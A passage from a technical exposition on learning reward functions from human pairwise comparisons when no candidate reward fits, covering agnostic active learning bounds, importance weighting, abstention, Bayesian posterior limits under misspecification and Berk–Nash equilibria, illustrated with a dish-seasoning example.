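where β is roughly √(d log n / n) and d is the VC dimension. The proof then needs an extra step, because replacing h_B with h\* can increase the margin as well as the observed difference, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that the difference increases by more. The more usual margins shrink like 1/√n, but this one shrinks like 1/n (apart from logarithms) when both error rates are close to zero. A learner with the looser margin would ask far more questions when the class fits well.

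After m comparisons, asked or inferred, the returned reward has an error of at most

ν + c × (D/m + √(νD/m)), where D = d log m + log(1/δ)

and c is a constant. Both terms after ν vanish as m grows. The second term shows that misfit also slows the learner down: at the same m, it is four times as large for ν = 0.32 as for ν = 0.02.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested DHM on thresholds and intervals on a line, with streams of 10,000 points. On one interval problem, it requested 2,141 labels. They generated the labels from a rule in the class and then added random noise, so they did not test stable judgments that no rule in the class can express, although the proof covers them.

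### Importance weighting: correcting for the choice of questions

A² and DHM measure fit by counting errors. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) presents a method designed to work with other measures of fit too, including the logistic loss behind the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, the learner chooses a probability p of asking the person for a judgment. If it asks, it weights the answer by 1/p. It then picks the reward with the lowest weighted loss.

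Dividing each recorded loss by p, the probability of asking, removes the bias that comes from choosing questions. Suppose a reward would incur a loss of ℓ on a comparison. The learner records ℓ/p if it asks and 0 if it doesn't. The average is p × ℓ/p = ℓ, the loss it would have recorded by always asking.

In the seasoning example, suppose the learner always asks about pairs in which both dishes are hotter than 0.6, and asks about other pairs with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 random pairs, about 160 are of the first kind, and the person takes the milder dish in all of them. Of the other 840, the person would take the milder dish in 160 and the hotter one in 680. The expected counts are:

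| | Milder dish preferred | Hotter dish preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 pairs | 320 | 680 |
| Answers the learner receives | 176 | 68 |
| The same answers weighted by 1/p | 320 | 680 |

A learner that ignored the weights would choose "milder is better", and more answers of the same kind would only reinforce that choice. The weighted learner chooses correctly, but weighting cannot help with comparisons that it never queries, because there are no answers to weight.

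Weighting adds variance. For a comparison on which a reward is wrong, the learner records 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 1/p − 1, or 9 for p = 0.1 and 99 for p = 0.01. In the table, the weighted total of 320 has a standard deviation of about 38. If the learner asked about the other pairs with probability 0.01, a single rare answer would count as much as a hundred ordinary ones, and the standard deviation would be about 126.

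Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the method is consistent for any distribution and any finite class if p never falls below some minimum, p_min. With N rewards and T comparisons, the weighted loss of every reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

(√2 / p_min) × √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss. The learner may set p by looking at all the earlier answers. This does no harm, because whatever those answers were, the next weighted entry is right on average. For p_min = 0.1, the bound allows for up to 200 times as many comparisons as passive learning, so the choice of p matters a great deal.

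They recommend setting p to the largest difference between the losses that any two remaining rewards could incur on the comparison. If the loss simply counts errors, p is 1 inside the disagreement region and 0 outside it. A probability of zero is harmless there because all the remaining rewards have the same loss, as in DHM. With graded losses, p can take values in between. The difference between two remaining rewards' losses is never more than p, so it is at most 1 after division by p, and the comparison between them cannot become too noisy. The learner keeps every reward whose weighted loss is within

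Δ_t = √((8/t) × ln(2t(t + 1)N²/δ))

of the lowest after t comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best reward always stays, and the true loss of the reward the learner picks after T comparisons is within 2Δ_(T−1) of the lowest in the class.

This margin is very cautious. In the seasoning example with δ = 0.05, a typical sequence of answers would not rule out "milder is better" until about the 1,200th answer, although eleven random answers are usually enough to pick the better reward. Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested two versions that are more practical, and these needed substantially fewer labels than passive learning for similar predictive performance. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues later removed the version space, which they say adds computation and makes learning brittle.

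### What the guarantee covers

For learners that count errors, the error rate on the reference distribution converges to ν. The reward itself may not converge if several rewards tie for the lowest error rate. Similarly, a learner run to a fixed precision ε may return any reward whose error rate is within ε of the lowest. For a person with an ideal heat of 0.51, "hotter is better" is wrong on 48% of pairs and "milder is better" on 52%, so a learner with ε = 0.05 may return either.

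The best-in-class reward also depends on the reference distribution. Suppose a restaurant serves only dishes with heats between 0.5 and 1, again drawn uniformly. A person whose ideal is 0.6 now chooses the milder dish in 92% of pairs. "Milder is better" becomes the best reward in the class, and ν falls from 0.32 to 0.08, although the person's taste has not changed. An agnostic learner trained on one menu therefore has no guarantee on the other.

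Within these limits, an agnostic learner with enough answers avoids the very bad surviving rewards that CAL sometimes ends on, except with a probability the designer can make as small as they like.

*Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) shows that for some realizable problems, where the class does contain the right reward, no agnostic active learner can match the worst-case performance of learners that assume realizability. Even so, *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that choosing the questions helps for every class in the non-realizable case, settling a question that had been open for two decades.

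### Counting errors and fitting a Bradley–Terry model

In a rich class, finding the reward that contradicts the fewest answers is often computationally intractable. Most systems therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for the error count. For the Bradley–Terry model this is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−z), where z is the reward of the option the person chose minus the reward of the other. Minimizing the logistic loss also minimizes the error rate if some reward in the class gives the correct probability for every answer, but under misfit the reward with the lowest logistic loss may not have the lowest error rate.

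For example, let the reward be w times the heat of a dish, where w can be any number. A positive w means that hotter is better, and a negative w means that milder is better. The person's ideal is still 0.6. In 70% of comparisons, the dishes have heats of 0.5 and 0.6, and the person takes the hotter one. In the other 30%, the heats are 0.5 and 1, and the person takes the milder one. Any positive w is wrong on 30% of comparisons and any negative w on 70%. The average logistic loss is

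0.7 × ln(1 + e^(−0.1w)) + 0.3 × ln(1 + e^(0.5w))

At w = 0, the slope of the loss is −0.035 + 0.075 = 0.04. The loss therefore decreases as w drops below 0 and reaches its minimum at about w = −2.1. The fitted model scores milder options higher and is wrong on 70% of comparisons.

The logistic loss favours a negative w because it depends on the size of the heat difference. A positive w makes confident mistakes on the pairs that differ by 0.5, and the loss penalizes these heavily. A negative w gets more pairs wrong, but their heats differ by only 0.1, so the penalty for each is small. The two criteria can also agree. When both heats are uniform between 0 and 1, both criteria favour "hotter is better".

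Importance weighting does not solve this problem. With the logistic loss, the weighted learner is guaranteed to converge to the lowest logistic loss in the class, not the lowest error. Here, its error is 70% when ν is 30%.

*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that the gap can exist even when the class contains a predictor with the lowest possible error rate. A low surrogate loss can then be arbitrarily uninformative about the error rate. One remedy is to collect several answers to each question and keep the majority answer. For classes that are closed under addition and scaling by positive numbers, and for a broad range of surrogate losses, the paper shows that minimizing the loss on majority answers leads to the lowest error rate as the number of answers per question grows. This result requires a predictor in the class that gets every majority answer right. Collecting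 more answers would not help in the example above, because the person always gives the same answer to the same question and every w gets some questions wrong.

### When fitting a model still works

*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) identifies conditions under which a learner can reach a low error rate by fitting a surrogate loss, even though no candidate function predicts the right probability for each answer. The main assumption is that the best-fitting candidate gives the higher probability to the answer the person is more likely to choose. Where the person's preference is strong, the candidate's estimate must also stay a certain distance from 50%, although it can be much closer to 50% than the true probability is.

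The paper gives an example, restated here with 100 features. Suppose the two options in each comparison differ in only one feature, and the person always prefers more of it. If the squares of the weights can sum to at most 1, the best-fitting candidate gives each feature a weight of 0.1. This candidate models the probabilities very poorly, giving a 55% chance to answers that are certain, but it favours the right answer every time.

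An active learner needs a stronger version of the assumption, one that holds for the best-fitting candidate in every region the learner might query. The region it queries changes over time, and when no candidate matches the human's judgments, the best-fitting candidate can change with the region. In the example with heats of 0.5, 0.6 and 1, a learner that asked only about the closer pair would fit a positive w, and one that asked only about the other pair would fit a negative w.

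The class must also be convex, which means that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Suppose a person prefers A to B 60% of the time, and the class contains only the estimates 70% and 49%. Their squared distances from the truth are 0.0100 and 0.0121, so they fit almost equally well, but the 49% estimate wrongly favours B. In a convex class, a candidate whose loss is close to the minimum must also make predictions close to those of the best-fitting candidate. The class of linear models is convex, but the two-reward seasoning class is not.

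Under these assumptions, the paper proves that its algorithm approaches the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve. The number of questions it needs grows with the required precision at the same rate as for earlier methods that assumed realizability. The algorithm works in rounds of increasing length. In each round, it fits a new model to that round's answers alone, then stops asking about comparisons on which all models close to the fitted one agree. Earlier methods pooled answers from all rounds, which is safe only if the same candidate is best in every region.

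These conditions are weaker than realizability as statisticians usually define it, because the probabilities can be far from correct. But they still require a candidate that reproduces every judgment once noise is removed. They cover people whose preferences are stronger or weaker than the class can express, but not the person in the seasoning example, whose judgments contradict both rewards on at least 32% of pairs. For passive learning, according to the paper, the assumption can fail on a small share of comparisons, and that share is then added to the error bound.

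The algorithm's output also differs from that of A² or DHM. For each comparison, it uses the model from the earliest round that settled the answer, so the final predictor combines several models and may not belong to the original class. It can predict which of two dishes the person would choose, but it doesn't necessarily give each dish a single number that a cook or a robot could maximize.

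## How many questions the guarantee costs, and what abstaining saves

An agnostic learner ends within a small error ε of the best reward in its class, but it may need so many answers that choosing the questions has little benefit. If some reward fits the person perfectly, a learner that chooses its questions can need only about log(1/ε) answers, compared with 1/ε for random questions. If the best reward still contradicts a share ν of judgments, and ν is well above ε, the learner needs about ν times as many answers as it would with random questions. In general, no algorithm can do better unless it is allowed to leave some comparisons undecided.

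### When the disagreement coefficient is large

The bounds for learners such as DHM contain the disagreement coefficient, θ, so their value depends on the class. θ has been small in the examples so far. It is 2 for thresholds, and therefore for the class of all ideal heats, and 1 for the two-reward seasoning class. It is large when many candidates each differ slightly from the same candidate, on different questions. Suppose a restaurant has a house dish and n specials, and each question compares the house dish with one special. One candidate always prefers the house dish, and each of the others prefers exactly one special to it. Each of the others disagrees with the first on only 1/n of the comparisons, but together they disagree about all n, so θ = n. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, find the same problem in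 decision trees, which sort items by testing one feature at a time. If n data points lie along a diagonal line, then for each point some tree separates it from the rest, and θ grows in proportion to n. If the points fill a regular grid and no path through a tree tests the same feature twice, θ grows no faster than a power of ln n.

A learner aiming for precision ε can ignore distances below ε, and *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) leaves them out of its definition of θ. Since no region has a probability above 1, θ is then at most 1/ε.

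### The upper and lower bounds

Up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the numbers of answers that guarantee an error of at most ν + ε are:

- DHM: θ × (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)
- random questions: d/ε + dν/ε²
- lower bound for any active learner: dν²/ε²

Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, credit the lower bound to Kääriäinen and to Beygelzimer and colleagues.

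The ν² term in the DHM bound arises because the disagreement region stops shrinking. Two rewards that each contradict a share ν of judgments can disagree with each other on up to 2ν of all comparisons, if they err on different ones. When two such rewards tie, no number of answers will separate them. The version space therefore keeps a width of about 2ν, and the disagreement region can keep a probability of about 2θν. DHM must examine roughly as many comparisons as a passive learner, dν/ε², but it asks only about those in the region. Multiplying dν/ε² by the region's probability gives θdν²/ε², apart from constants.

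A simple case shows where the lower bound comes from. Suppose a share 2ν of comparisons is difficult, in that the person's answers to them split almost evenly, and the candidates disagree only on these. The best candidate is wrong on nearly half of them, so its error is about ν. To get within ε of that error, the learner has to detect a lean of about ε/ν from an even split. Detecting a lean of b in a coin takes about 1/b² tosses, so the learner needs about ν²/ε² answers, or d times as many if there are d separate groups of difficult comparisons. An active learner can ask only about the difficult comparisons. A passive learner draws one about once in every 1/(2ν) comparisons, so it needs about 1/ν times as many answers.

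For a precision of ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and θ, the terms are:

| | ν = 0.02 | ν = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Main term, chosen questions (dν²/ε²) | 4d | 1,024d |
| Main term, random questions (dν/ε²) | 200d | 3,200d |
| Other term, chosen questions (d log²(1/ε)) | 21d | 21d |
| Other term, random questions (d/ε) | 100d | 100d |

With 2% misfit, choosing the questions keeps most of its benefit. With the 32% misfit of the seasoning example, it reduces their number by a factor of about three at best, and a θ above three would cancel even that in the DHM bound. Higher precision does not help, because going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 makes every main term a hundred times larger and leaves their ratio unchanged. In a realizable problem, by contrast, the ratio between the other two terms grows from about 5 at ε = 0.01 to about 5,000 at ε = 0.000001.

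The early results for A² reflected this limit. Price and Zhou recount that A² learns a threshold on a line with about log(1/ε) answers, as long as ε is more than 16ν. For ν = 0.02, the error guarantee is then no better than 34%.

### Misfit without noise

It would be natural to blame these costs on random answers, since a person who answers like a coin is obviously hard to learn from. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that a person with perfectly stable tastes can be just as expensive. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, restate his theorem. It needs only two candidates, which agree on at least one comparison and disagree on infinitely many. For any active learner with a fixed limit on its questions for each precision, there is a reference distribution and a fixed rule for the person's answers under which it needs on the order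 of

(ν²/ε²) × log(1/δ)

answers to get within ε of the better candidate with probability 1 − δ. Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning".

Repeating a question to such a person is useless. A new question reveals one more judgment, but there is no reason to assume that judgments on other comparisons resemble it. The learner can only estimate the proportion of comparisons each candidate gets right, as a pollster estimates a vote. Among the comparisons on which the candidates disagree, none is a better guide to that proportion than any other.

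In the seasoning example, the learner needs more answers as the candidates come closer to a tie. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that at least half of n random answers favour the worse reward is at most e^(−2n(½ − ν)²). With an ideal of 0.6, ν is 0.32, and 47 answers bring this chance below 5%. With an ideal of 0.51, ν is 0.4802, and the learner needs about 3,800 answers. It can skip them only if either reward is acceptable, which means accepting a precision of about 0.04.

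A learner that knew the person had an ideal heat could find the better candidate with a single question. "Hotter is better" is the better candidate exactly when the ideal is above 0.5, and the person's choice between any two dishes whose heats have a midpoint of 0.5 shows whether it is. A learner that assumes nothing about how the judgments depart from the class needs thousands more answers. Relying on the assumption is also risky, because one of the two dishes might contain coriander, and the person could be choosing on that basis instead of heat.

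The condition that the candidates disagree on infinitely many comparisons also matters. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study people whose answers never vary. They point out that if two candidates differ on only K comparisons, K questions are enough, because the learner can ask about each one. A menu of 20 dishes makes 190 pairs, so 190 answers identify the better seasoning reward with certainty, even for an ideal of 0.51. A menu of 100 dishes makes 4,950 pairs, so a random sample of 3,800 takes fewer questions.

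For random questions and two candidates, Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound of order K^(1/3)/ε. Their learner memorizes the answers it has received and, for all other questions, uses the candidate that looks better. They leave open the case of active learning with more than two candidates and unvarying answers.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that when people's answers are noisy but never close to 50/50, savings of the log(1/ε) kind are possible for every reference distribution if and only if two numbers are finite. One is the diameter, the largest number of comparisons on which two candidates differ. The other is the star number, the size of the largest set of comparisons where some candidate has, for each comparison, a rival that differs from it on that comparison and no other in the set. They concede that a class of practical interest is unlikely to meet both conditions.

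### Removing θ from the main term

If θ is larger than 1/ν, the DHM bound is worse than the bound for random questions. Hanneke's 2025 result shows that choosing the questions always helps. The main term in the bound for its algorithm doesn't include θ for any class, and it equals the main term for random questions multiplied by a factor proportional to ν.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, describe the idea behind the algorithm and apply a similar one to random questions with noisy answers. Their version works in rounds:

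1. Drop the rewards whose observed error is clearly above the lowest.
2. Among the rest, look for two rewards whose errors nearly tie but that disagree on a large share of comparisons.
3. Move every comparison on which those two disagree into a separate set, and repeat until no such pair is left outside it.
4. Treat the separate set and the remaining comparisons as different problems, and start the next round inside the set with stricter limits.

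If two rewards nearly tie but disagree widely, the person must agree with each about half the time on the comparisons where the two differ. These are the difficult comparisons in the lower bound, and the algorithm finds them by comparing rewards in pairs. DHM uses the disagreement region of the whole version space, which also includes comparisons where only one unusual candidate differs from the rest. In the restaurant with n specials, that region contains every comparison. But no two candidates differ on more than two comparisons, so the pairwise test would set no comparisons aside when n is large.

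The gain is still limited to a factor of about ν because the algorithm can only go straight to the difficult comparisons. Answers to those are split almost evenly, and the algorithm needs as many of them as the lower bound requires. Two rewards with errors near ν disagree on at most about 2ν of comparisons, so when ν is small, the difficult comparisons are rare and going straight to them saves many questions. In the two-reward seasoning class it saves none, because the candidates disagree about every pair and random questions work just as well. This does not conflict with Hanneke's theorem, since bounds of this type ignore constant factors and 1/0.32 is only about three.

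### Better questions and richer questions

Some classes of rewards may need far fewer questions than the worst-case bound. Price and Zhou therefore compare their learner with the best possible one for the same class and reference distribution. If any learner can reach an error of order ν with m questions, theirs can do so with about m × log N questions, where N is the number of rewards. They also prove that improving on the log N factor in general is NP-hard, and so presumably infeasible for large problems.

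In one of their examples, restated here with N = 1,024, each of 1,024 comparisons singles out one candidate, and each of ten further comparisons splits the candidates in half. In a realizable problem, the answers to those ten identify the right candidate. The candidates disagree about all 1,034 comparisons, so learners that rely only on the disagreement region pick comparisons more or less at random and take about a hundred questions to reach the first of those ten.

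Price and Zhou's learner gives every reward a weight and looks for comparisons on which the weighted vote is close. To cope with misfit, it changes the usual halving search in two ways. A contradicted reward loses about 18% of its weight but remains a candidate. The learner also draws its questions from a range of informative comparisons, because the best reward might get the most informative one wrong, as with the coriander dish.

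The guarantee requires ε to be at least some constant times ν. Even if that constant were 1, a class with ν = 0.32 would be guaranteed only at most 64% error, a worse bound than tossing a coin gives. The method suits a class that nearly fits the person's judgments.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues aim instead for an error of at most (1 + ε)ν, so a class with ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.5 yields an error of at most 3%. Substituting a precision of εν into the lower bound gives d/ε², which does not depend on ν. However, ν is unknown, and estimating a small ν takes at least on the order of 1/ν answers. Their algorithm avoids this step by monitoring the version space. If it stops shrinking, rewards that are far apart must have similar errors, which is possible only if ν is not small. The drawback is that the algorithm's bound grows with θ²/ε².

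The learner can also get around the lower bound by asking a different kind of question. *Active classification with few queries under misspecification* (Kontonis et al., 2024) proposes threshold statistical queries, which ask whether a total over many examples exceeds some threshold. In the seasoning example, the learner could ask, "Do you take the hotter dish in more than half of all pairs?" One truthful answer would identify the better reward even for an ideal of 0.51, but the person would have to estimate that fraction.

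They study halfspaces, which include the answers that linear rewards give to comparisons. Suppose a halfspace in the class always gives the likelier answer, and each answer received differs from it with probability at most η, where η is below one half. Then the number of such queries needed to reach an error of η + ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε). This saving disappears when the misfit can be arbitrary. They prove that no learner can then do better than 1/ε queries, even for singletons, where each candidate picks out one item, much like the restaurant with many specials.

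### Abstaining

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy keep ordinary questions and change what the learner may conclude. For any comparison, it can predict A, predict B or abstain. They score the result by Chow's risk, which dates from 1970:

risk = P(wrong prediction) + (½ − p) × P(abstention)

A random guess is wrong half the time, and the penalty for abstaining is set slightly below that, at 0.49 when p = 0.01. The aim is a risk within ε of ν, the error of the best reward in the class, which never abstains.

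Their simplest example has a single comparison, and the person chooses A with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. One candidate predicts A and the other predicts B. A learner that has to pick one needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to find the better one, and a wrong pick adds 2ε to its error. Abstaining counts as an error of ½ − p, and the better candidate has an error of ½ − ε. The difference is ε − p, which is less than ε, so a learner that abstains meets its target without asking any questions.

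The same calculation works for misfit. Suppose two rewards disagree on a share q of comparisons. On each of these, the person's answer contradicts exactly one of the two, so their errors there average q/2. Abstaining on all of them costs (½ − p)q, which is pq less than the average. If the overall errors of the two rewards differ by g, the better one is g/2 below the average. Abstaining therefore beats the better reward whenever

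g < 2pq

The argument holds regardless of why the answers contradict a reward. Agnostic learning takes many questions because rewards that disagree widely can fit the answers almost equally well. A learner that can abstain doesn't have to determine which fits better.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm starts out like the other agnostic learners, but after each round it also checks how far apart the surviving rewards are. If two of them are far apart relative to the precision of the estimates, it stops. It then pairs its current best reward with another survivor, predicts where the two agree and abstains where they differ, choosing the partner that gives the lowest observed risk. With high probability, the result has a lower risk than the best reward in the class. If all the survivors are close together, the disagreement region is small, by the definition of θ, and the learner continues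 at little cost. The total number of answers is at most of the order of

(dθ/p²) × log²(d/(pεδ))

For classes with a bounded θ, this grows only with log²(1/ε), whether or not any reward fits the person.

In the seasoning example, suppose an abstention counts as 0.4 of an error, so that p = 0.1. The learner queries 738 random pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of "hotter" answers is within 5 percentage points of the true share with 95% probability. If the observed share lies between 45% and 55%, the true share lies between 40% and 60%, so both rewards are wrong at least 40% of the time and abstaining on everything does no worse than using either one. Otherwise, the learner picks the reward that most answers agree with, which must be the better one. These 738 answers are enough for any ideal, whereas a learner that always has to choose needs about 3,800 for an ideal of 0.51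 and about 375,000 for an ideal of 0.501.

The saving depends heavily on the penalty for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.49, the same procedure takes about 74,000 answers, far more than it takes to choose a reward for an ideal of 0.51. Kääriäinen's lower bound also still holds. If the learner replaces each abstention with a coin toss, the expected penalty on that comparison rises by p, so the error can be as high as ν + ε + p. Abstaining avoids the lower bound only if the person, or something else better than a coin toss, decides the remaining comparisons.

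When the class contains the right reward and the answers are merely noisy, the algorithm rarely abstains. If the person gets 10% of answers wrong, ε is 0.01, and p is at most 0.2, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's result limits abstentions to 5% of comparisons.

Searching a large version space for the best pair of rewards can be slow. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives a faster algorithm that abstains only on comparisons where the person's answers are nearly 50/50. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents it as the first computationally efficient algorithm to achieve exponential savings without assuming low noise. The rule suits an undecided person, but someone with stable tastes has no such comparisons, however badly the candidate rewards fit. The 2022 paper treats misfit in a separate extension. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner may abstain even on a comparison the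 person is sure about, because two flawed rewards disagree on it.

### What an abstaining reward learner would produce

When the learner abstains, it ends with two rewards and a partial ranking, in which A ranks above B only if both rewards favour A. For example, if one reward is freshness plus heat and the other is freshness minus heat, the learner ranks the fresher of two dishes higher when they differ more in freshness than in heat, and leaves all other pairs undecided.

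A partial ranking is enough for predicting choices, but a cook or a robot has to act. Either could rule out every option that some other option beats under both rewards, then ask the person to choose among the rest. How much this helps depends on the reward class. With freshness and heat, this rules out a stale dish if a fresher one of similar heat is on the menu. With "hotter is better" and "milder is better", it rules out nothing, because every dish beats every other under one of the two. Chow's risk would add the same abstention penalty for each undecided pair, whether it involves two dishes nobody would order or the two best on the menu.

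## Bayesian learners: a limit that depends on the questions, or no limit

Most reward learners in use keep a posterior over the candidate rewards, as Merker and colleagues do, or fit a single reward by maximum likelihood. They neither eliminate candidates nor abstain. Each answer shifts belief towards the candidates under which it was more probable, so one contrary answer rarely does lasting harm. If the questions come from a fixed distribution, such a learner usually settles on one reward even when none fits, and which one depends on the distribution. The learner may never settle if the questions are chosen based on its current beliefs.

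### Where the posterior goes when every candidate is wrong

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to a posterior as data accumulate and no candidate is right. Under certain conditions, all the probability ends up on the candidates closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the person chooses A over B with probability p and a candidate gives that choice probability q, the divergence for this comparison is

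D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when q equals p and grows without limit as the candidate's probability for a choice the person sometimes makes approaches zero. A candidate's overall divergence, K, is the average of D over the query distribution.

In the seasoning example, suppose the learner assumes 10% of answers are slips. "Hotter is better" then gives the hotter dish a 90% chance of being chosen, and "milder is better" gives it a 10% chance. The person's tastes are stable, so p is always 0 or 1. A candidate's divergence is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 on a pair it gets right and ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 on a pair it gets wrong. Over random pairs, K is 0.68 × 0.105 + 0.32 × 2.303 = 0.81 for "hotter is better" and 1.60 for "milder is better".

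*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a short argument for why a Bayesian learner with two candidates converges to the one with the smaller K. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that answer. The logarithm of the odds is then a sum with one term per answer, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between the two values of K. Here the difference is 0.79, so after n answers the odds in favor of the candidate with the smaller K have grown roughly like e^(0.79n).

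The same calculation can be done by counting answers. Each "hotter" answer multiplies the odds in favour of "hotter is better" by nine, and each "milder" answer divides them by nine. Twenty random questions yield 13.6 "hotter" answers and 6.4 "milder" ones on average, a lead of 7.2. If the odds start even, that lead brings them to 9^7.2, or about 7 million to one, in favour of "hotter is better", which is the better of the two rewards but is still wrong on 32% of pairs.

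*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very large classes and gave rates of convergence. Its theorem requires independent observations from one fixed distribution and a prior that puts enough probability near the closest candidate. The paper also describes a harmless kind of misfit, in which a learner wrongly assumes normally distributed errors but can still find the correct regression curve. Maximum likelihood has the same limit as the posterior because the prior's influence fades as answers accumulate.

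Berk showed that the posterior need not converge in any sense when several candidates tie for closest. In the seasoning example, this happens if the person's ideal is 0.5. Each reward is then right on exactly half of all pairs, so the lead of one over the other is a random walk. After 100 answers the lead is typically about eight, which gives odds of 43 million to one for whichever reward is ahead. With further answers, those odds will keep reversing indefinitely.

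### Different questions, different limits

If some candidate reproduces the true answer probabilities, its divergence is zero on every comparison, so it has the lowest average divergence under any query distribution that distinguishes the candidates. When no candidate does, changing the query distribution can change which one has the lowest average divergence.

Suppose the person's ideal is 0.6 again, but the learner asks only about dishes with heats drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1. The person takes the hotter dish in only 22% of these pairs. After twenty questions, "milder is better" leads by about 11 answers on average, which gives it odds of about 40 billion to one. That reward disagrees with the person on 68% of pairs from the reference distribution.

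Richer classes have the same problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, so the strength of a preference reflects both how large the difference is and how easy it is to notice. In one example, options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The person chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. In each pair, the person usually chooses the option with the higher reward. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B first, because B is chosen over C so often.

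Xing proves that when preferences are weak, the fitted rewards are approximately a least-squares fit to the log odds of the answers, with each question weighted by how often the learner asks it. In the example, this fit puts A back in first place, with no change in the answers, if the learner asks about A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs.

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) found this dependence in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward for each reply, but a model with limited parameters can't express every reward. They prove that DPO picks the expressible reward with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, weighted by how often the data compare each pair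 of replies.

Their example has three replies with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Near its starting point, the model can express only rewards of the form α, −α and 0. Its best choice is a negative α, which ranks the second reply first and gets only one of the three pairs wrong. But if nearly all the data compare the first reply with the third, the best fit is α = 1, which ranks the best reply last. Data that mostly compare the first two replies lead to α = −0.5, and data that mostly compare the last two lead to −2. These fits assume unlimited data from a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so collecting more of the same comparisons does not help.

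### When beliefs choose the questions

Berk's theorem assumes a fixed query distribution, but an active learner's query distribution depends on its beliefs, which depend on earlier answers. A reward can be a stable end point only if it best fits the answers to the questions the learner asks while believing that reward is correct.

Esponda and Pouzo turned this condition into a general definition for people or firms that act on a wrong model of the world. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of actions and a belief that meet two requirements:

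1. The actions are optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to candidates with the lowest K, averaged over the consequences of those same actions.

For a preference learner, the actions are questions, and its rule for choosing questions replaces optimal behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The reverse does not hold, because some equilibria may be unreachable from any reasonable starting belief.

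The learner in the seasoning example can choose its questions by either of two rules. It still assumes a 10% slip rate and starts with an even belief. The removal rule is meant to find dishes to take off the menu, so it draws random pairs from the half of the heat scale that the currently favoured reward ranks lower. The serving rule is meant to find dishes to serve, so it draws random pairs from the half ranked higher. When the belief is even, both rules choose a half by coin toss.

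| | While "hotter is better" leads | While "milder is better" leads |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rule | asks about heats 0 to 0.5; the person always takes the hotter dish | asks about heats 0.5 to 1; the person takes the milder dish 92% of the time |
| Serving rule | asks about heats 0.5 to 1; the person takes the milder dish 92% of the time | asks about heats 0 to 0.5; the person always takes the hotter dish |

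Under the removal rule, once "hotter is better" takes the lead, every later answer supports it. "Milder is better" can lose an early lead, but if it is still ahead after the first few answers, its odds also grow without limit. The learner approaches certainty in "hotter is better" 56% of the time and in "milder is better" the other 44%. As with CAL, the outcome depends on chance early on, although this learner never rules anything out.

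Under the serving rule, each reward leads to questions that count against it, so the belief never settles. After about 97% of answers, the learner's probability for "hotter is better" is 10%, 50% or 90%, and it changes with every answer. The mix of questions does converge, with 54% of them concerning the hotter half of the scale, which is exactly the mix on which the two rewards fit equally well.

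Standard measures of information would not favor either of these rules. The two candidates predict opposite answers to every pair with the same confidence, so every pair has the same expected information. A tie-breaking rule that a programmer might add without much thought therefore determines whether the learner has two possible limits or none.

Esponda and Pouzo describe a similar case in which no pure choice is stable. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. It believes that demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, but the true values are 42 and 4. When it charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts sales of 10 units at the high price and revenue of 100, compared with 68 at the low price. The monopolist therefore raises the price and sells only 2 units. Every demand curve in its range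 that fits this result predicts more revenue at the low price, so it lowers the price again. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices, charging the low one 35 times out of 36, and believes that both bring in the same revenue, although they actually bring in 68 and 20.

Their definition fits active learners only loosely, because it assumes that each action is the best one for the current period. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) uses a broader kind of equilibrium that drops this assumption and no longer requires a single belief to justify every action in the mix. This broader kind suits a learner that asks a question for what it may learn later.

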